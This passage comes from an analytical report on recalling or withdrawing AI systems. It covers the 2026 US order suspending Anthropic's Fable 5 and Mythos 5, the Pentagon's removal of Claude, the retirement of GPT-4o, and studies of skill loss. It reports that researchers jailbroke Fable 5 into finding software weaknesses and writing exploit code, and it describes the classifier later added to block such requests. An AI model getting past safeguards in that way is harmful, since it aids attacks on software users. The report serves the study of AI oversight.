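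Financial analysts also seem to have relied on ChatGPT. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Their earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9%. That gap seems too large to be explained by a month without a four-month-old chatbot, so investors may have feared a longer or wider ban.

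### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release.

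On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

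Lutnick cited laws meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, but did not explain the danger. The reasons emerged later. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it and that Amodei had declined. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export controls bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not reviewed it.

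Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could write the same attack code.

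The company had an interest in the results of those tests, since the flaw was in its own product. But Amazon was not the only one to get past the safeguards. An official at Britain's AI Security Institute said his team had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours for single questions, and within two more days for some multi-step tasks. The government also had an interest in the dispute, because Anthropic was already suing it over a Defense Department blacklisting.

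### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In his second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick reported "significant progress" and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

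Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models.

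### Why withdrawal was so quick

The suspension depended on central hosting. Customers sent requests over the internet to servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners and never held a copy of the model, so Anthropic could cut them off without their help. It could not have done this with an open-weight model they had downloaded. Central hosting also let Anthropic restore access in a day, with a new safeguard already in place. A suspension like this meets Collingridge's test for a decision that is easy to correct.

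The shutdowns were imprecise, though. In the United States, an order about foreigners also cut off Americans because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. OpenAI could block users in Italy by location, but they could get around this with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that number presumably counts everyone who had access to Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, so few of them could have rebuilt their work around it.

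Anthropic's older models also stayed online, so customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. If, for example, Fable 5 was worth 80 units to its users and the older Opus 4.8 was worth 70, the benefit lost (B in the earlier inequality) was 10 rather than 80, and a much smaller harm could justify the order. The difference was probably larger for organisations using Mythos 5 to find security flaws.

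### Costs to customers and allies

Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson objected to measures that discriminated against partners. Two leading French politicians called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support their own AI companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to find every internal tool that used the models, switch it to another model, and check whether contracts and regulations allowed the substitute.

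Unlike the Italian studies, these complaints and legal advice do not measure what anyone lost. The loss of trust may be the greater harm. Some European lawmakers described the American power as a "kill switch", and a government that fears such a switch has a reason to buy elsewhere even after access returns.

### Bargaining power or pressure to restore access

The two cases can be read as showing that regulators can act fast and get companies to accept conditions. OpenAI added notices, forms and an age check that ChatGPT had lacked. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 when the White House asked, then fixed it within 18 days of the model's shutdown. The order may also have influenced other companies. OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal"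 if they did not cooperate.

The other reading is that pressure to restore access builds within days. On 18 June four members of Congress wrote in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that businesses and public agencies had come to rely on advanced AI, and asked Lutnick for his criteria and timetable to bring the models back. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued.

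The government's legal position was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had told companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. A quick settlement reduced the chance that a court would rule against the new power.

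The short suspensions do not settle the matter, because the companies were under pressure as well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have liked a government that could turn off its best products. A company will accept conditions only if

K < cT

where K is what the conditions would cost it, c is what it loses for each day of suspension, and T is the number of days it expects the suspension to last if it refuses. If Anthropic lost 2 units a day and expected the government to give way after 20 days, it would accept conditions costing up to 40. If it expected the government to hold out for only five days, it would accept no more than 10. So both readings can be true. A suspension can win conditions, while pressure on the government limits how demanding they are.

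Evidence of what each regulator wanted at the start would help show whether it got that or settled for less. The Italian authority published its conditions more than two weeks before ChatGPT returned, and OpenAI met most of them, which supports the view that suspension gives regulators bargaining power. Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence but did not name a safeguard that would end the controls, so outsiders can't tell which happened in Commerce's case. Commerce's risk assessments from before and after the new classifier would show whether the danger had fallen or the government had only become less willing to continue the controls.

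Later suspensions could better test whether users' dependence forces regulators to give way. If it does, regulators should restore widely used products sooner, or on easier terms, than new ones. The opposite happened with ChatGPT, which had been out for four months and stayed off in Italy for longer than Fable 5 was suspended. But a ban in one country is much less disruptive than a worldwide one. Later cases could also show how long a suspension lasts when the company refuses every condition.

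The Italian authority had reserved the right to take further urgent measures if OpenAI did not properly meet its conditions. It was unhappy with the information campaign but left ChatGPT running, and later imposed the fine that the court annulled. It may have been reluctant to cut users off again, but a poor information campaign would have been a weak reason for a second ban anyway.

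## Removing Claude from the Pentagon's classified networks

Unlike Fable 5's customers, the US Department of Defense had plenty of time to become dependent on an AI system. It had used Anthropic's Claude models for classified work for more than a year before it set out to remove them in February 2026. The removal took about seven months, during a military conflict with Iran.

Officials had vetted Claude and agreed to buy it, so it did not reach the department as a fait accompli. But its removal is a good test of how hard it is to replace an AI system already in use. The government had publicly committed itself to removing Claude, and the users were soldiers and officials, who could hardly campaign against an order as Uber's riders had. The remaining obstacles were the practical difficulty of replacing Claude and a legal fight over how the government had gone about removing it.

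### How Claude became the only model on the classified networks

The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a top-secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the requirements for classified work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted it there. OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied models only for unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

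The department therefore depended on one supplier partly because its own process for admitting others was slow. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, later said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

Analysts used Claude to sort satellite images and drone footage, identify possible targets and search large collections of intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to any weapon. Staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software.

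### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's contract terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon fires without a person approving each target. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

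Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), the Pentagon can already collect information such as people's social media posts and gun permits, and critics fear AI would make that power far more intrusive.

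The department held that the law and the military should decide how to use a weapon or a tool. In a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), it said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". An official told Axios that the two prohibited categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate with a company over individual cases.

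On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat made sense only if the department thought it needed Claude. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

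### Seven months and three deadlines

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to do so. Hegseth repeated the six-month limit about an hour later. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the military. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The health department said it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to identify any work that depended on the model. Meanwhile, the military was using Claude in its attack on Iran, which began the weekend after the order, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

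The military's deadline moved twice. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. In early March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave staff 180 days from the date of her memo, or until 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reported that she issued a second memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

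The final deadline was 33 days later than the first, but this is a poor measure of how hard Claude was to remove. Six of those days came from counting from a different date. The other 27 came from a second memo, which Davies issued a week after Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders. The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies probably reissued the order so that it would not depend on a designation the judge had blocked.

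On 10 September, two weeks after the original deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

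In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of that month, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* ("Pentagon 'completely stops' using Claude") (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the BBC's report. These sources said Claude sorted imagery and helped find targets, which is much of what Maven does, so their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's. If they are right, the department overran its original six-month deadline by about five weeks.

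Paperwork accounted for some of the time. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn Davies's second memo into its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice only on 9 July and gave them until 1 September to remove every Anthropic product.

### Replacing the model and replacing what people had built around it

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine said it could be done in minutes. Most of the difficulty came from the approvals a new model needed and from everything people had built or learned while using the old one.

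In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one contractor said recertifying systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence software company, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took the department about seven months. It may have hurried the approvals, or saved time by putting new models into systems it had already certified. It had also been negotiating with the other companies about classified work before the order, so some of the preparation may have happened before the seven months began.

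Software built around Claude took more effort to replace. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, which used many prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Claude Code. Other developers faced losing the AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude, which could be difficult when one company's software ran inside another's.

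The disruption to each contractor depended on how it had prepared. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not rely on a single AI supplier for any of its work. Ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had begun replacing Claude within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Staff, especially those who had built the most around Claude, also had to learn what mistakes a different model makes. Experienced users knew which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

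Some work became slower. One official told Reuters that staff were using Excel for searches that Claude had done. Another official, who paid for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This official blamed the department's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

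Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster, but a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither offered measurements, and both had a stake in the comparison, since Michael was defending the decision to remove Claude and the contractor stood to lose access to it.

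### Why some staff delayed on purpose

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff there were "slow-rolling" the removal because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Some contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

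Delay of this kind can be rational. A team gains by waiting if

pS > D

where p is the chance that the government lifts the order, S is the switching cost the team would then avoid, and D is what it expects to pay for being late. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to rebuild its workflows and thinks there is a 40% chance of a settlement. Waiting saves it 40 hours on average, so it will wait unless being late would cost it more than that.

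A government can therefore speed up a withdrawal by convincing people that it will not change its mind, but this one sent mixed signals. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Fear of punishment still pushed staff to comply. One official said nobody wanted to end a career over the matter.

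### The lawsuits

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had initially warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it offered no evidence that this was possible. Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, so the military had to remove Claude itself. In contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when the June export-control order arrived.

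The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. It found that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude was a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

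The lawsuits made the removal more expensive and less certain, and forced the government to narrow it. Hegseth at first barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. His lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

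But the department could have avoided much of this risk. Lin never required it to keep Claude, and she wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier. Its legal trouble came from labeling Anthropic a danger and trying to cut it off from other customers. A regulator that wants to withdraw a product from a whole market can't simply stop buying it. The regulator has to give reasons that will hold up in court, which the EPA failed to do with asbestos.

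The timing also favoured the government, because the department had moved most of its classified work to other models by the time Lin gave her final ruling. Even if Anthropic had won both cases, it would only have gained the right to compete for the work again, against rivals that already had the approvals and the rebuilt software.

### Depending on one supplier and depending on the technology

The department could remove Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold models that did similar work. In February an official conceded to Axios that these companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses and that Claude would be hard to replace quickly. In June the department was still testing their models, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), but three months later those models were doing most of the classified work.

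This is evidence about how hard it is to leave one supplier, but it does not show that the department could have given up large language models altogether. The staff who went back to Excel could still do some tasks without AI, but the department never tried to do all of Claude's work that way. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it called what the department was buying "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. The judges left the choice of supplier to the department, and nobody in the case proposed that it do without a supplier.

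The department was relying on AI more by the end of the removal than before it. One official told Vincent that staff had to run finished work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. Having several suppliers should make it easier to remove one of them in future, since another approved model will already be in place. It may also make AI as a whole harder to give up, because more people will build their work around it and no single company's failure will interrupt that work.

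The Defense Department found it hard to avoid Anthropic completely. In April, while the military was removing Claude, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws. OpenAI, which had replaced Anthropic within hours, had to add protections against domestic surveillance to its own agreement after a public backlash.

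The distinction matters most when the harm comes from the technology and not from one company. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but it distrusted Anthropic. Replacing the supplier dealt with that complaint. If the department had been worried about hidden flaws in large language models generally, the seven-month replacement would not have solved the problem, because the new models would have had hidden flaws too.

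## What users and workers lose when an AI tool is withdrawn

When the Pentagon replaced Claude, the staff who had built the most around it had the most to relearn. People who use an AI tool for their own purposes can also lose a familiar way of working, a kind of companion, or a skill they have stopped practising. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT shows how users react to such a loss, and studies of doctors, students and programmers show how well people work once the AI is gone.

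### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Most users lost access at once, with no option to keep the older model. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

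OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now let users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of replies, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This time OpenAI went ahead, although developers could still use a version of the model in their own programs.

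The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. It comes to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. It is also a share of all users, but only paying customers could still choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

### What users said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% did both. One person with a creative business called the unannounced loss "a huge blow to business". Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe the protesters rather than ChatGPT users in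 general.

Being forced to switch seems to have angered people separately from the loss itself. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also discussed users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai treats this as suggestive because 31 posts is a small sample.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o was removed and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that attachment shortens the time regulators have to act. That is plausible, but no regulator was involved in this case, and the sample included only people who were already reacting to the removal.

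Users' attachment to a tool may also be part of the harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model can be a safety concern because its users fight to keep it. If so, attachment adds both to what users lose (B in the earlier inequality) and to the harm a withdrawal would avoid (H). A regulator can therefore infer from a large protest that withdrawal will be unpopular, but not whether it would do more harm than good.

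### What a regulator can learn from OpenAI's second attempt

Most users had already switched by February. GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for six months, free users had been forced to move, and OpenAI had changed the newer models in response to complaints. It also gave two weeks' notice. A regulator could similarly close a system to new users, give existing users a fixed period to move, and withdraw it when few people still use it.

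In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation from whichever model the user had picked, including GPT-4o, to a different one. Users objected to this too, but a regulator worried about emotional dependence could require such switching without ordering a recall.

A gradual withdrawal lets the harm continue while people switch to alternatives. If a system does 10 units of net harm a month, a six-month transition allows another 60 units, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that in disruption and opposition. OpenAI could wait because it was retiring an old product, not responding to an emergency.

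OpenAI's retreat in August is also weak evidence that a regulator would have to retreat. The protesters were paying customers who could cancel their subscriptions. A regulator doesn't depend on subscriptions, though a company may encourage its users to complain, as Uber did. OpenAI also had another model to offer, while a regulator withdrawing a whole class of systems would have no replacement.

### Polish doctors after AI arrived

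Switching chatbots is mostly a matter of habit and preference, but working without AI also takes skill. The most frequently cited study of lost skill is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, at random. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Adjusting for patients' age and sex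 hardly changed the result.

The study did not randomise the comparison between the two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the published objections, considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

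Two other results in the study suggest caution. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before AI arrived. Either the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else, such as the workload, had lowered detection on every day. About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%. The women's drop may partly reflect the tendency of unusually high rates to move back towards the average.

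### Norwegian doctors after AI was removed

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study does not show what happens after a withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

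Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish effect may be temporary.

This is good news for a regulator considering withdrawal, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. Within the study's margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%, a drop almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and their progress may have hidden some loss.

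Other colonoscopy research is mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though doctors may have improved with time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

### People who never learn the skill

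Experiments give clearer evidence that people do worse immediately after losing AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading task with 168 people. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems after the researchers removed it, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. The AI group also skipped more problems.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with a chatbot. They did better than other students during practice but worse when they later worked alone. A version designed to act as a tutor avoided most of this harm. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 programmers by Shen and Tamkin in which those with AI ended up weaker at reading and debugging code.

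*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that these experiments do not show a lasting loss. Several of them involved people learning something new and show that AI can stop a skill from forming. This may be the larger problem for regulators in the long run. A profession can probably go back to working unaided as long as most of its members trained without AI, but each new group of trainees who relied on it makes that harder.

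### A model of irreversible dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask when dependence on AI becomes permanent. Like Lambiotte's model, it assumes that people lose skills they don't use, but it adds that relearning is slow for anyone with little skill left. Its main equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work people hand to AI. The part before the minus sign is learning, which happens at a speed set by α and only on work people still do themselves. The part after it is forgetting, at a speed set by β. The small number ε, which the model sets at 0.01, lets people learn from scratch.

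If people stop using AI (D = 0), those at half of full skill improve at a rate of 0.255α. Those at zero skill improve at 0.01α, about 25 times slower, because they have almost nothing to build on.

In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. In simulations, human skill settled above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability was below 0.80 on the same scale. It settled at 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, which they call a hypothesis because it comes from the model and was not measured. They also used the Polish study to set one of the forgetting rates, assuming that AI caused all of the decline in that study.

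The word "irreversible" needs qualification. In Park and colleagues' equation, relearning a skill from zero takes exactly as long as learning it the first time. For a doctor, that means years rather than the centuries of practice they write that a society might need to recover. If α is 1 per year, people who give up AI completely regain half of full skill in about 4.6 years from zero, or 2.1 years from a tenth. Dependence lasts in the model mainly because people keep delegating while the AI is available, and a ban would stop that. But a hospital could not accept several years of poor work, so the slow start is still an obstacle, even if it is not permanent.

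Some practice also helps in the model, though perhaps less than its designers imply. When the AI's ability is 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their work unaided nearly doubles the skill they keep, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full skill.

### Skills people have safely given up

Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. A specialist quoted by The Hospitalist said that machines have taken over thousands of small skills, mostly to society's benefit, but that no earlier machine could replace attention, creativity and reason. People can also put the time they save to better use.

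*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why calculators may be a poor guide. A calculator is very reliable and replaces a narrow skill, and mistakes usually matter little. Language models make more mistakes and take over broader abilities, such as writing and judgement, that people also need to notice mistakes. Park and colleagues tested the point about saved time with a two-skill version of their model. Moving time from one skill to the other helped slightly when AI could do only one of them, but people lost both skills once AI could do both.

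Losing mental arithmetic is harmless partly because calculators will stay available. A regulator that may have to withdraw an AI system can't assume that the system will stay available, so losing a skill that nobody misses today can make it much harder for people to stop using the system later.

### Where lost skill weakens oversight

Many losses from a withdrawal matter to users but don't make AI harder to supervise. For example, missing GPT-4o's personality doesn't make someone worse at judging its successor. But oversight does weaken when people lose the skills they need to check the system's work or take over from it.

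Checking AI's work often takes the same skills that AI replaces. Companies that let AI write software usually rely on people to review it, but reading and debugging code were among the skills that suffered in Shen and Tamkin's study. People may also stop checking before they lose the ability. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by accepting AI's answers unchecked but everyone is worse off when most people do. Hila proposes that institutions set rules for checking, because individuals have little reason to start checking on their own.

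Taking over from automation is hardest when the need is rare and urgent. Park and colleagues cite research in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of whether they knew what was happening around the aircraft. Pilots kept their manual skills better than the mental skills they had left to automation. The US aviation regulator recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight.

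Good results with AI can hide a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first with optional AI help and then without it. Those who had asked for help got 3.42 right per minute when working alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the gap may not all be due to AI. But the helped group's earlier scores overstated how well they would do alone. A regulator that counts on staff to take over when a tool is withdrawn should therefore ask for tests of their unaided work.

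The AI system at the Polish centres switched itself off on randomly chosen days during normal work. This gave doctors regular practice without it and let the centres see how well they did unaided. Patients who came on those days were at a disadvantage, because doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of their examinations, compared with 25.3% when the AI was on.

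## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run, and anyone can download them and pass them on. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw GPT-4o because it ran every copy. The Pentagon had its own copies of Claude, but it knew where they were and could remove them.

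Because Anthropic hosted Fable 5, it could add a safeguard for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but this doesn't change the copies people already have, and someone who wants to misuse the old version has no reason to replace it. People also alter their copies. For example, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compressed to run on one server with eight Nvidia chips.

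A government can still order people to stop using a published model, but the order mostly affects people who obey the law. Suppose H stands for all the harm the model does, and a is the share of it that comes from people who would comply. The earlier inequality then becomes

aH > B + S + P

In the earlier example, a regulator refused a system before release because it would do 100 units of harm and bring 80 of benefit. But if the model's weights are already public, and criminals who would ignore a ban do four-fifths of the harm, a ban prevents only 20 units of harm and deprives honest users of all 80 units of benefit. The regulator therefore does not ban it. An open-weight release can thus be a fait accompli on its first day, before anyone has reorganized their work around it.

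### Barnett's ratings

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Releasing a "catastrophically dangerous" model is one of the five. Training one is another, even if its developer keeps it private, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The weights of the leading open models are only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

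Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Dependence makes restraint expensive and unpopular, but a government willing to accept that could still act. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, presumably because a company can lose political power and leaves behind nothing that spreads by itself. New York's reversal on Uber between 2015 and 2018 fits that rating.

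Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help develop a model that would, and models that someone could modify to do either. He admits that nobody can yet measure where this danger begins, so a government could not use his ratings to decide whether a particular model is safe to publish.

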